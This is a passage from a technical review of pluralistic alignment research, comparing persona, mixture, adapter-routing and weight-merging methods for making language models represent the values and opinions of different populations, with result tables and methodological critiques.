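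The fine-tuning may not have been necessary. In the same study, Shetty and colleagues replaced the community models with copies of Mistral-7B that had only been given roles in a prompt. Six of these copies covered 44 percent of the values and ten covered 49 percent, about the same as the fine-tuned models.

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a system called EthosAgents. For each situation, one model generates six personas, each with a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One example is a "Public Health Steward" who values collective wellbeing and reasons as a utilitarian. Another model writes a comment for each persona, and the main model combines the comments in the same three modes. With Qwen2.5-7B as the main model, six personas covered 44 percent of the values and a single persona covered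 38 percent, so most of the coverage did not depend on having several personas.

VISPA leaves out both community models and personas. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, start from a list of 31 values, including benevolence, tradition, fairness and karma. A small model scores how relevant each value is to the question and selects the top six. The system then writes one comment for each selected value by changing a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes internally as it processes text. At each of several layers, it replaces the activation h with

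h + ε · v

where v is a direction associated with the value and ε is the size of the change. To find v, Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of texts about the same scenario, one expressing the value and the other opposing it. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the activations. During writing, the system uses the smallest ε that makes the classifier confident that the value is present. The main model combines the six comments as before.

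The table shows what percentage of the listed values were covered for VITAL's health situations. The second column of figures comes from Shetty and colleagues' test of a prompt that asks for diverse views. The later papers leave this out of their comparisons.

| Main model | Alone | Asked for diverse views | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
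| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

The two later systems, EthosAgents and VISPA, both beat Modular Pluralism with all seven main models. However, the simple prompt does better than EthosAgents with four of the seven. VISPA beats the prompt with every model, but by less than four points with five of them.

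The later papers also compare the systems on Modular Pluralism's original tasks, with Llama 2 13B as the main model. VISPA had a distributional distance of 0.25, EthosAgents 0.38 and Modular Pluralism 0.56. However, Feng and colleagues had originally reported distances for Modular Pluralism of 0.24 on MoralChoice and 0.29 on GlobalOpinionQA with the same main model. The 0.56 comes from a rerun by Zhong and colleagues on the first 1,000 cases, which may not be typical. Modular Pluralism's coverage was also lower in the rerun, at 22 percent compared with 29 percent originally. VISPA's coverage was 30 percent, well above the rerun but only slightly above the original result.

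Two volunteers compared VISPA's and Modular Pluralism's answers to 100 health situations. They judged VISPA's answer more pluralistic in 65 percent of cases and less pluralistic in 34 percent.

The choice of values had little effect on coverage. With Llama 2 7B, six values picked at random covered 34.0 percent, and the six most relevant covered 35.9 percent. The choice mattered more for matching distributions, where relevant values reduced the distance from 0.28 to 0.18. The selection also strongly favours some values. Harmfulness was among the top six in 66 percent of the situations used to test coverage, but ubuntu, an African ethic of shared humanity, was among them in fewer than 1 percent.

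VISPA's components represent values rather than populations, so nobody has to show that the "benevolence" component represents a real community. But benevolence also has no members to count, so a census or survey can't supply its mixture weight when the system is supposed to match a population.

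## Can prompted personas be combined into a population?

A persona takes only a few sentences to write, so a developer can make hundreds of components from one language model without training any of them. To combine them into a population, the developer also needs a mixture weight for each. In silicon sampling, the weights come from a survey, because each persona stands for one respondent. Newer systems learn the weights from people's writing, take them from psychological research, or calculate them from census figures. These methods don't help if the personas all answer alike, because changing the weights cannot add a view that every persona lacks.

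### Weights learned from people's writing

Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, train a small network to choose between personas while the language model stays fixed. The method starts from records of what a population wrote, such as film titles paired with reviews. Nobody needs to know who wrote them. The starting point is the mixture formula with personas as the groups:

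P(y | x) = Σ_k π_k(x) · P(y | x, g_k)

Here x is the film, y is a review, g_k is a persona description and π_k(x) is that persona's weight. The weights depend on the film because different people review different films. Critics might write a larger share of the reviews of an art-house film than of an action film.

The persona gate is the part of the network that sets these weights. An encoder turns the film title and each persona description into lists of numbers, and two trained matrices adjust those lists. The gate multiplies the film's adjusted list by each persona's to get one similarity score per persona. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Two personas with scores of 2 and 1 would get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

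Language models tend to write similar texts even under different personas, so Bui and colleagues also put an exemplar in the prompt, meaning one real record from the population. A second gate chooses it. For persona k, exemplar j's score is its similarity to the film plus its similarity to the persona, and softmax turns these scores into weights Ω_kj. The full formula is

P(y | x) = Σ_k π_k Σ_j Ω_kj · P(y | x, g_k, x_j, y_j)

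To produce one review, the system draws a persona, then an exemplar, and asks the language model to write.

Training adjusts the gates to maximise the likelihood, which is the probability that the whole mixture assigns to the real records. Suppose there are only two pairs of persona and exemplar, and the language model gives a real review a probability of 0.001 under the first and 0.01 under the second. (Real reviews have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.) With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the mixture's probability is 0.0037. With the weights swapped, it is 0.0073, so training shifts weight towards the second pair for films like the one reviewed.

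The experiments used 100 personas and 1,000 exemplars, which make 100,000 pairs. Running the language model on every pair for every review would take far too much computation, so training uses only the four pairs with the highest combined weights. During training, the system also hides each record from the exemplar gate while predicting it, because the gate could otherwise learn to put the correct answer in the prompt.

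Developers can write the personas themselves or extract them from the records. To extract them, Bui and colleagues convert each record into a list of numbers and apply K-means, an algorithm that groups similar records into a chosen number of clusters. A language model then summarises each cluster as a persona description.

They tested the method with Llama 3 8B on news articles, restaurant reviews and two sets of film reviews, generating 5,000 texts for each and comparing them with real ones. The encoder represents each text as a vector, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the average and spread of the two sets of vectors. A lower FID is better. MAUVE also measures how closely the two sets match, but higher is better. The table compares the mixture with the best rival prompting method on each measure.

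| Texts | FID, best rival | FID, mixture | MAUVE, best rival | MAUVE, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News articles | 1.98 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 1.77 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 3.53 | 1.13 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| IMDB film reviews | 2.48 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

The personas were not the main cause of these large gains. On AG News, removing the exemplars raised the FID from 0.95 to 3.69, slightly worse than Llama 3's 3.54 with a plain prompt and no personas, though the temperature settings differed, so that comparison isn't exact. The learned weights did help once exemplars were present. When Bui and colleagues instead picked personas at random and gave each its most similar exemplar, the FID was 1.81 rather than 0.95.

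The trained gates also work with other language models. When Gemma 2 replaced Llama 3, the FID fell to 0.49 without retraining. Training the gates requires access to the model's output probabilities, which many commercial products don't provide.

The results are weak evidence about values because they measure whether texts resemble real ones in style, subject and opinions about films and restaurants. Clusters of texts also need not correspond to social groups. In one experiment, Bui and colleagues had a language model sort the AG News personas into world, sports, business and technology reporters, which correspond to newspaper sections rather than social groups. The likelihood measures how good the match is to the population's total output, so a high score doesn't show whether any single persona resembles a group of people.

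### Weights from research on human values

Components that represent values, like VISPA's, could take their weights from psychology, where researchers count how many people put a particular value first. The usual framework for this is Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which arranges ten values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring values serve compatible goals and opposite ones conflict, so someone who cares a great deal about power, for example, tends to care less about universalism, which concerns the welfare of all people and of nature. More broadly, the circle contrasts openness to change with conservation, and self-enhancement with self-transcendence (concern for others).

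In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) wrote a persona prompt for each value. The power prompt begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and then mentions status, prestige and control over people and resources. Seven open models answered a standard 40-item values questionnaire under each prompt, 100 times per item. The researchers then mixed the answers in five ways.

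Equal weighting gives each of the ten personas 10 percent of the weight. Three other schemes use the share of people for whom each value is dominant. They differ in how they handle people without a dominant value, who make up 53 percent by Yehudai and colleagues' estimate. The fifth scheme gives more weight to personas whose answers, taken alone, best reproduce the human pattern.

The middle column of the table shows how each scheme would treat a value that is dominant for 10.4 percent of people. The last column gives the average score of the seven models, out of 100.

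| Treatment of people without a dominant value | Weight of the example value, percent | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None: all ten personas count equally | 10.0 | 79.4 |
| Leave them out and rescale the rest | 22.1 | 80.9 |
| Divide them equally among the ten personas | 15.7 | 81.8 |
| Represent them with the unprompted model | 10.4 | 82.8 |
| None: weights depend on each persona's own score | varies | 78.8 |

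The best scheme beats equal weights by only 3.4 points, while the models' own averages range from 74.5 to 86.7. It ranks first for six of the seven models, so its advantage is fairly consistent on this questionnaire. However, Yehudai and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

The advantage disappeared on other tests. Yehudai and colleagues also gave the models five questionnaires about personality and behaviour, such as donating to charity, and checked whether each value correlated with the same behaviour as in human studies. For all seven models, equal weights matched the human pattern slightly better than the scheme with the unprompted model did, with average correlations of about 0.61 and 0.60 respectively. Some of the human data are also limited. The results for one charity game, for example, come from 46 Israeli business students.

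The scores also don't measure whether a simulated population gives the right answers. For the values questionnaire, Yehudai and colleagues calculate how strongly each pair of values is correlated across the simulated people. They use these correlations to draw a map that places related values close together, then rotate, shift and rescale it to fit the human map as closely as possible. A perfect match scores 100. If every simulated person rated tradition one point too high, the correlations and the score would stay the same, so a simulation could score well while seriously overstating how much a country cares about tradition.

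The winning scheme assigns 53 percent of the population to the unprompted model. Surveys have found that models' default answers skew towards secular and self-expression values, and a test based only on correlations doesn't directly penalise that skew. The task may also be easier than it looks, because the prompts describe the values in Schwartz's terms and the questionnaire measures the same ten values. A model can therefore do well partly by recognising the theory.

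The 53 percent figure is doubtful. Yehudai and colleagues take it from *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020), which classified about 92,000 respondents to the European Social Survey. About 30 percent of them fitted none of the ten types. That share ranged from 18.7 percent in Sweden to 54.0 percent in Israel, and 53.0 percent is the figure for Hungary in one round of the survey.

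The unclassified people may still have a dominant value. Witte and colleagues worked out an ideal ranking of all ten values for each type, and a person belongs to a type if their ratings correlate with its ideal ranking at 0.5 or more. The ideal ranking for the power type puts security and achievement right after power, because they are its neighbours on the circle, and universalism near the bottom. Someone who puts power first, followed by universalism and benevolence, could therefore go unclassified.

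The shares of the types vary just as much between countries. In the same survey round, 32.0 percent of people in Finland belonged to the Universalism type, compared with 2.0 percent in Lithuania. A single set of "human" weights would be badly wrong for at least one of these countries, so a developer who wants to simulate a country needs that country's data.

### Weights from sampled respondents

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, build personas directly from a country's World Values Survey data. They draw real respondents and base one persona on each person's answers to ten questions. These questions underlie the two contrasts that Zhang and colleagues used, between traditional and secular-rational values and between survival and self-expression. A language model wrote a sentence beginning with "You"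 for every possible answer in advance, and each persona consists of the ten sentences that match one respondent's answers.

The system prompts the model with a new survey question under each persona, records the probability of every answer, and averages these probabilities across personas. This is a form of silicon sampling that describes personas by their stated values instead of demographic details, so the weights come from the sample.

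Abels and colleagues tested it with twelve models, including versions of GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 and Gemma 4, on 35 other questions from the survey. They chose nine places whose values are near the extremes of the global range, such as Ghana, Japan, Jordan and Sweden, and added the United Kingdom. The error is the difference between the predicted and real average answers, divided by the length of the scale.

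They compared the value personas with prompts that told the model to answer as a typical human, as a typical person from the country, or as a person with given demographic characteristics. The value personas had the smallest error for most combinations of model and country. The largest gains came in countries where the other prompts did badly, such as Ghana, so the gap between well-represented and poorly represented countries narrowed considerably. Relatively few personas were enough to produce most of the improvement.

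Adding the country's name made little difference to value personas but a large difference to demographic ones. This suggests that the ten sentences already contain most of what a model would infer from a nationality.

Some persona sentences described only the respondent's answer, while others also discouraged the model from reading too much into it, for example from assuming that an opponent of homosexuality is conservative about everything. The cautious versions gave smaller errors, which fits the worry that personas invite stereotypes. Sentences also worked better than the respondent's raw answers. Yehudai and colleagues found something similar. When they replaced their value prompts with a completed questionnaire, the average correlation with human behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.42, although the largest OpenAI model they tested did slightly better with the questionnaire.

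The comparison with the other prompts is uneven, because only the value personas use survey answers from the people they are meant to predict. Some of the test questions are also close to the ten inputs. A person's views on homosexuality, for example, are a strong clue to their views on divorce. An ordinary statistical model could use the same ten answers, but Abels and colleagues don't include one in the comparison. Such a model beat language models in Boelaert and colleagues' tests, so without one here it's unclear how much the language model contributes. The method can extend an existing survey to questions it didn't ask, but it can't replace a survey in a country that has never had one.

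Even with value personas, the simulated answers varied too little. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* describes the same fault in several other methods, which put their predictions for World Values Survey questions on only a few answers. Raising the temperature spreads the answers out, but it also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues' calibration step avoids this by changing the probability p_k of answer k to

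q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · exp(β · r_k)

where r_k is the answer's number on the scale and ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to sum to one. T is the temperature. The second factor tilts the distribution towards one end, and the system chooses β so that the average returns to its original value.

Suppose a persona's probabilities on a five-point scale are concentrated on 4, and T is 2. The table shows the percentages before and after each step.

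| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 70.0 | 15.0 | 3.94 |
| Temperature only | 5.4 | 10.9 | 17.2 | 45.5 | 21.0 | 3.66 |
| Temperature and tilt | 2.6 | 6.7 | 13.9 | 47.9 | 29.0 | 3.94 |

The variance, a standard measure of spread, rises from 0.50 to 0.92 while the average stays the same. Abels and colleagues chose T for each question by fitting it to the human answers to all the other questions. The calibrated answers were about as varied as the human ones, and the error in the averages didn't change.

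Calibration corrects the amount of variation but not necessarily its source. A population's variance is the variation within its members' predicted answers plus the variation between their averages. Calibration doesn't change each persona's average, so the differences between those averages remain. Suppose two groups of personas differ by half a point on average, while the real groups differ by two points. Calibration can produce the right total spread by making every persona less certain, but the groups of personas will still differ by half a point.

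### Weights from a census

Demographic Pluralism, the method of Wu and colleagues, predicts opinion for narrow demographic groups, or cells, and adds up the predictions. It needs no survey answers from the target country. For each question, a language model selects any relevant characteristics from education, religion and ethnicity, and the system always includes age and gender. Every combination of values for the included characteristics is a possible cell.

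Public statistics usually give the share of each characteristic separately, so the system multiplies these shares to estimate the share of people with each combination of characteristics. This assumes that the characteristics are unrelated. If 20 percent of a country's people are over 65 and 30 percent have no religion, the system estimates that 6 percent are over 65 with no religion, but the true figure is 2 percent if only a tenth of people over 65 have no religion. The system removes combinations with a share of zero, asks a language model to reject implausible ones, and rescales the remaining shares to sum to one. About a third of the combinations remain, an average of 32 for each question in each country.

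A model then writes a short biography for each cell and one to three opinions that a person in that cell might hold. For a question about Germany's influence in the European Union, it wrote three opinions for working-age Belgian men with higher education and no religion: that Germany has too much influence, about the right amount, and too little. A second model answers the survey question once for each opinion, giving a probability for every option. The system averages these probabilities within each cell and then combines the cells.

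The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance from real answers on GlobalOpinionQA for four answering models. The last two columns use equal weights and remove one part of the method.

| Model | Modular Pluralism | Population weights | Equal weights | One opinion per cell | Several opinions, no cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.329 | 0.288 | 0.287 | 0.306 | 0.302 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.337 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.340 | 0.311 |
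| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.268 | 0.385 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.337 | 0.284 | 0.276 | 0.396 | 0.315 |

The full method beats Modular Pluralism with every model. When the health questions from VITAL are included, Wu and colleagues report reductions of 8.4 to 26.4 percent. On GlobalOpinionQA, most of the benefit comes from asking for several opinions. With only one opinion per cell, the method does worse than Modular Pluralism for three of the four models, but asking for several opinions without demographic cells beats Modular Pluralism with all four. Adding the cells improves results further, but by less. On the health questions, the choice of characteristics matters more, and using all of them for every question worsens results the most.

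Nobody knows how common each opinion is, so all the opinions within a cell count equally. If a model lists three opinions about Germany, each gets a third of the cell even if hardly anyone holds one of them. The shares also depend on which opinions the model happens to list. In an Argentine example about air pollution, Mistral 7B included the view that it was a very big problem, but the larger Qwen3 32B didn't. Qwen3 32B's texts were more detailed and varied, but using it to write all the biographies and opinions made the predictions slightly worse overall (0.279 compared with 0.268, with Qwen2.5 as the answering model).

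Equal weights did slightly better than population weights, which is odd for a method that tries to match a population. In the Belgian example, the largest of the 29 cells has about 12 percent of the population and the smallest about 0.02 percent, yet with equal weights each counts for 3.4 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger cells have larger errors, so giving them less weight helps. The evidence for this is slight, since on GlobalOpinionQA the rank correlation between a cell's weight and its error was 0.06 in poorer countries and almost exactly zero in rich ones. Their measure of error also compares each cell's predictions with the whole country's answers instead of those of the group it represents, so a cell that correctly predicted an unusual group's answers would count as wrong.

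Two methods that learn from survey answers are a harder test for Demographic Pluralism. Fine-tuning on response distributions, as Cao and colleagues did, was much better with Mistral 7B, scoring 0.217 against 0.292 on the same test questions (lower is better). Fine-tuning was worse with the other three models. With Qwen2.5, however, the fine-tuned model scored 0.539, while prompting the untrained model with the country's name scored 0.394. The training seems to have failed there, so that result is little evidence for Demographic Pluralism. The other method, Prompts to Proxies, keeps the language model fixed and uses regression to learn each country's weights for a pool of prompted personas. Demographic Pluralism beat it by between 0.01 and 0.07 with all four models in the 19 countries where Wu and colleagues could compare them. Weights learned from real answers therefore don't guarantee a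 better population than equal weights on a different set of personas.

Wu and colleagues also tested the cells themselves, which few such studies do. The individual survey records let them work out how real people had answered in 79 percent of the cells. With Qwen2.5, the average distance was 0.267 for cells and 0.211 for the countries they make up, so some errors cancel when the system adds the cells together. Part of the difference may also be noise, since a narrow cell can contain very few respondents.

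Using several opinions instead of one reduced the distance for cells by 30 percent, nearly as much as for countries, so the improvement doesn't come only from errors cancelling out. But the test doesn't compare each cell's prediction with a national prediction. If the national prediction were just as close to the cells' real answers, the demographic details would not be helping the model predict how the groups differ.

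## Can group components sit inside one network, and do they beat shared weights?

Prompted personas and community models each respond to a question separately, and a later step combines their outputs. A developer can instead put the components inside one network, as adapters that a small trained part called a router switches on and off. In *CUMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a system and argue that a model cannot represent conflicting values if all groups share its weights. Their system outperformed shared weights on three datasets. But the theorem behind their argument doesn't cover ordinary language models, and the experiments don't rule out other explanations for the gain.

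### How CuMA chooses adapters

CuMA (Cultural Mixture of Adapters) adds eight LoRA adapters to each layer of a frozen model with eight billion weights, either Llama 3.1 or Qwen3. It turns the user's demographic profile into a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". A separate frozen model converts the sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers, e_d. Similar profiles get similar lists, which helps the router handle profiles that weren't in its training data.

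As the model processes each word or word fragment, the router in a given layer receives two things: h, the layer's internal representation of the text so far, and e_d. It computes one score for each adapter:

s = W_r · [h ⊕ e_d]

Here ⊕ means joining the two lists end to end, and W_r holds the router's trained weights. (The implementation uses a small two-layer network for this step.) The router keeps the two adapters with the highest scores, and softmax turns those scores into weights g_i that sum to one. The other six adapters get a weight of zero. The layer then computes

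h' = W_0 h + Σ_i g_i · B_i A_i h

where W_0 is the frozen matrix and B_i A_i is adapter i. The choice of adapters therefore depends on both the question and the person asking it.

For survey questions, training raises the probability of the answer that a person with the given profile chose. The main loss is −log P(y | x, d), where d is the profile. A second term penalizes routing that relies on only a few adapters. It equals 8 · Σ f_i P_i, where f_i is adapter i's share of the text and P_i is the average probability the router gives it. The term is 1 if the text is spread evenly over all eight adapters and 4 if it is split evenly between two. Its weight is a hundredth of the main loss's.

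Training for open-ended replies has a second stage that uses preferences, with either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes eight replies for the same user, GPT-4o compares each with the original model's reply, and training reinforces the replies that score above the average of the eight.

Nobody assigns an adapter to a group, but when Sun and colleagues averaged the router's choices for each of 65 countries, the countries formed clusters similar to those on a well-known map of world values, such as a Confucian cluster. Different demographic groups shared 76 percent of their adapters on maths problems but only 18 percent on survey questions. The adapters therefore correspond loosely to clusters of people, but no adapter has a specific population whose answers it should match. The router's weights aren't population shares either. To estimate a country's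 response distribution, a developer would still have to run CuMA on many profiles and average the results using weights from a census or survey.

### What the mean collapse theorem proves

Sun and colleagues use the name mean collapse for the failure they want to avoid: when groups' values form distant clusters, a model with shared weights settles on an average that suits nobody. Their proof treats answers as points in a space. The population is a mixture of two bell curves with centres μ_1 and μ_2 and population shares π_1 and π_2, but the model has to be a single bell curve. Training minimises KL(P‖Q), where P is the population and Q is the model. The best centre for the model is then

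μ* = π_1 μ_1 + π_2 μ_2

If the groups are equally large and their centres are δ standard deviations apart, the population's density at the midpoint between them is about 2 · exp(−δ²/8) times its density at either centre. For δ = 6, that is about 2 percent, so the model's peak falls where there are almost no people. The model's distribution also has to be wide enough to cover both groups.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the model's predicted distribution has only one peak. A language model gives each answer option its own probability. Suppose half of a population chooses 2 on a ten-point scale and the other half chooses 9. A single bell curve would centre on 5.5, but a language model can put half its probability on 2 and half on 9, which minimises the same KL divergence. The theorem doesn't show that a language model must fall short of this prediction, although real training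 may still do so, for instance because updates that help one group undo those that help another.

The proof also doesn't show that separate adapters are necessary. The solution avoids the collapse by letting the prediction depend on the profile d, so each group gets its own peak. A model with shared weights can do this too if the prompt contains the profile. Suh and colleagues' single SubPOP adapter worked this way and clearly outperformed prompting. Experiments are needed to determine whether separate adapters do better.

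### What CuMA's results compare

The main test used WorldValuesBench. Accuracy is the percentage of individual answers a model predicted correctly, and distance is the earth mover's distance from the human answers. HydraLoRA is an earlier system with several adapters and a router that takes only the model's internal representation of the text as input.

| Method | Trained weights, percent of model | Llama accuracy | Llama distance | Qwen accuracy | Qwen distance |
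|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 0 | 37.1 | 0.31 | 34.9 | 0.29 |
| One LoRA adapter | 0.37 | 34.3 | 0.25 | 40.1 | 0.27 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100 | 45.3 | 0.22 | 45.5 | 0.22 |
| HydraLoRA | 2.31 | 46.5 | 0.24 | 45.4 | 0.28 |
| CuMA, small adapters | 1.53 | 48.9 | 0.19 | 49.0 | 0.20 |
| CuMA | 4.15 | 50.5 | 0.19 | 50.6 | 0.19 |

CuMA beats full fine-tuning by five points of accuracy with both base models. How to interpret this gap depends on whether the shared-weight models also saw the profile. They probably did, because the standard prompt for this dataset begins with the person's age, gender, country and five other attributes, although Sun and colleagues never say so outright. HydraLoRA's router would then also have indirect access to the profile, because h already reflects the text of the prompt. CuMA's advantage would come from giving its router the profile a second time,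 since the other models would also have information about who is answering.

Removing parts of the Qwen version shows how much that second route matters. Without the profile vector, accuracy fell from 50.6 to 47.1 percent, but the distance rose only from 0.188 to 0.197. When Sun and colleagues also removed the term that keeps all the adapters in use, the distance rose to 0.266, close to HydraLoRA's. Most of CuMA's advantage over HydraLoRA on this measure may therefore come from balancing the adapters rather than from routing by demographics. A variant that used all eight adapters for every answer reached 48.1 percent accuracy and a distance of 0.227, so choosing only two adapters accounts for about half of CuMA's lead in accuracy over full fine-tuning.

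The LoRA result looks suspiciously weak, because with Llama a trained adapter was less accurate than a persona prompt with no training. Sun and colleagues list one learning rate for each base model, 0.000005 for Llama and 0.00002 for Qwen, but a rate that suits one method can be far too low for another. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1 on a maths test at a very low learning rate, against 52.8 for plain LoRA. When each method ran at its best rate, however, plain LoRA beat most of the variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) similarly concludes, from new tests of ten LoRA methods, that poorly chosen learning rates create a false impression of progress.

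Size is a less convincing explanation for CuMA's lead. CuMA trains 11 times as many weights as the single adapter, but the version with small adapters also does far better than the single adapter. That version's eight rank-8 adapters together have as many weights as the single rank-64 adapter, and its remaining weights are in the router.

*CoCoA* (2026) compares shared and separate adapters more directly. It trains one adapter for each of ten language settings, so its components stand for language communities. A single adapter trained on all ten datasets with the same objective cut the main bias score from 36.4 to 17.2, about 91 percent of the reduction that separate adapters achieved. On a second score, whose ideal value is 50, the shared adapter did worse, scoring 56.2 compared with 50.3 for the separate ones. Part of that gap arose because the separate adapters had individually tuned loss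 weights; with the default weights, they scored 53.5. The remaining 2.7 points may reflect modest interference between the settings.

### Does lower entropy mean higher fidelity?

Sun and colleagues also cite the entropy of the answers as evidence of mean collapse. It was about 1.38 for models with shared weights and 1.17 for CuMA, and they interpret the higher figure as hedging. But the right entropy depends on how much the people in a group disagree. An entropy of 1.17 is too low for a group that splits evenly among four answers, which has an entropy of 1.39, and too high for one that is nearly unanimous. In the tests of Modular Pluralism, higher entropy accompanied better results because the original model had been overconfident. CuMA's lower entropy would support the claim of fidelity only if it were closer to the entropy of the human answers.

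The earth mover's distance is better evidence because it uses the human answers, but it is harder to interpret when profiles are detailed. Few respondents share all eight attributes. If only one person matches a profile, the target is a single answer, and a model scores best by putting all its probability on the median answer of similar people, even when those people disagree. Accuracy similarly rewards predicting the most common answer. According to *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), changes that improve predictions of individuals can make the overall distribution worse.

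CuMA's accuracy with Qwen fell only from 50.6 to 48.1 percent on profiles left out of training, while HydraLoRA's fell from 45.4 to 36.2. However, these profiles were new combinations of traits such as age, gender and education within countries that the training data covered, so the test doesn't show how accurate CuMA would be for an unfamiliar country.

On open-ended prompts, GPT-4o chose CuMA's replies over those of the original Qwen model 78 percent of the time on Community Alignment and 77 percent on PRISM, compared with 69 and 65 percent for full fine-tuning. GPT-4o had also supplied the rewards for this training, but the gap was similar when the models were trained with DPO on people's choices. Five researchers who checked 100 cases largely agreed with GPT-4o. They compared the replies with cultural profiles from the World Values Survey rather than asking members of each culture, so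 a stereotyped reply could have done well.

### Merging weights instead of routing

Another way to put several components into one network is to train them separately and average their weights. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, did this with preferences about replies. They used three pairs of opposites: simple or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. They trained one model for each of the six preferences, with GPT-4 supplying the comparisons. When a user chooses one preference from each pair, the system combines the three matching models:

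θ = w_1 θ_1 + w_2 θ_2 + w_3 θ_3

Each θ is a full set of weights, and the w's sum to one. The components stand for tastes in style and content rather than groups of people.

Merging weights can give different results from the mixture formula, which averages probabilities. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and outputs yes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). If one group's model has θ = 4 and another's has θ = 0, they output yes 98 percent and 50 percent of the time. Averaging their probabilities gives 74 percent, but averaging their weights gives θ = 2, which corresponds to 88 percent. Merging weights therefore need not reproduce the population's answers, even with correct population shares.

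In Jang and colleagues' tests, the strongest alternative to the merged models was a single model trained on all eight combinations of preferences, with the chosen combination in the prompt. They compared the two approaches with each other and with several simpler ones on 50 prompts. With GPT-4 as judge, the merged models won 55.2 percent of their comparisons on average and the single model won 52.5 percent. With human judges, the single model won 58.7 percent and the merged models 55.3 percent. In direct comparisons between the two, people preferred the single model 56 percent of the time.

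Merging scales better as preferences are added. With n pairs of preferences, a single model has to learn 2^n combinations, while merging requires training only 2n separate models. When Jang and colleagues added "sassy" and "sarcastic" styles, they trained two new models and left the old ones unchanged, whereas the single model needed retraining on 16 combinations. GPT-4 then preferred the merged models in 59 percent of comparisons, but Jang and colleagues didn't repeat this test with people.

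*MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses four adapters, one each for the values of instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. Each training example is a pair of replies, both scored on every value, and it goes to the adapter for the value on which the preferred reply leads by most. To merge the adapters, Kim and Lee keep the largest fifth of each adapter's changes. For each weight, they then choose the direction, up or down, with the greater total change and average the changes in that direction. A change counts for more if it improves the value its adapter stands for. Finally, they train the merged adapter on preferences again while keeping it close to the four originals.

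With Qwen2.5-7B, MAPES averaged 49.0 across five benchmarks, compared with 42.3 for ordinary DPO. A single adapter trained on the same selected data scored 46.0, so separate training contributed about three points. Before the final training, the model produced by the merging rule scored 35.7, below the original model's 41.2. A plain average of the four adapters scored 46.4 with no further training.

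This comparison is better controlled than CuMA's. Kim and Lee matched the number of training steps for most of the methods, chose each method's learning rate on held-out data and repeated every experiment three times. They also measured the directions in which the four values would push the original model's weights. The average cosine similarity was +0.51, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. For 71 percent of the weights, the four values would not all push in the same direction, compared with 87.5 percent expected for four unrelated values. Kim and Lee accept that these figures don't show that improving one value must harm another.

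The values of opposing political or religious groups may conflict more than honesty and helpfulness do. MAPES can't show whether they do, because it produces one set of weights meant to satisfy all four values, and none of its components represents a population.

### When components turn out nearly identical

Reward models can also contain several components. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each component scores a reply separately, and a router uses the prompt to set the weights for averaging the scores. Training uses ordinary comparisons between replies, with no labels for users or topics.

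Wang and colleagues found that conventional training produces nearly interchangeable components. The router gives them almost equal weights, and none is noticeably better at the prompts it receives. Wang and colleagues then kept the architecture and data the same but changed the objective to reward the router for choosing few components per prompt, using all of them across the dataset, and giving them different patterns of scores. The components then specialised in topics and tasks, such as competition maths, summarising a text or giving personal advice, rather than representing people or values.

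This specialisation made the model easier to adapt. Wang and colleagues froze the components and adjusted only the router, using 50 comparisons that reflected a new preference, such as a liking for humour. Average accuracy across seven preferences rose by 25.8 points to 72.1 percent, while the conventionally trained version gained 9.6 points and reached 53.5 percent. On ordinary preferences, the specialised model scored about the same as a single reward model (83.8 versus 83.5 percent) and slightly below the conventional version (84.8 percent).

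Both versions had the same architecture, so the result is good evidence that the objective matters and that having eight adapters doesn't guarantee eight distinct perspectives. The result also fits CuMA's findings, where removing the balancing term worsened the distance far more than removing the profile vector did.

### Training on the answers without components

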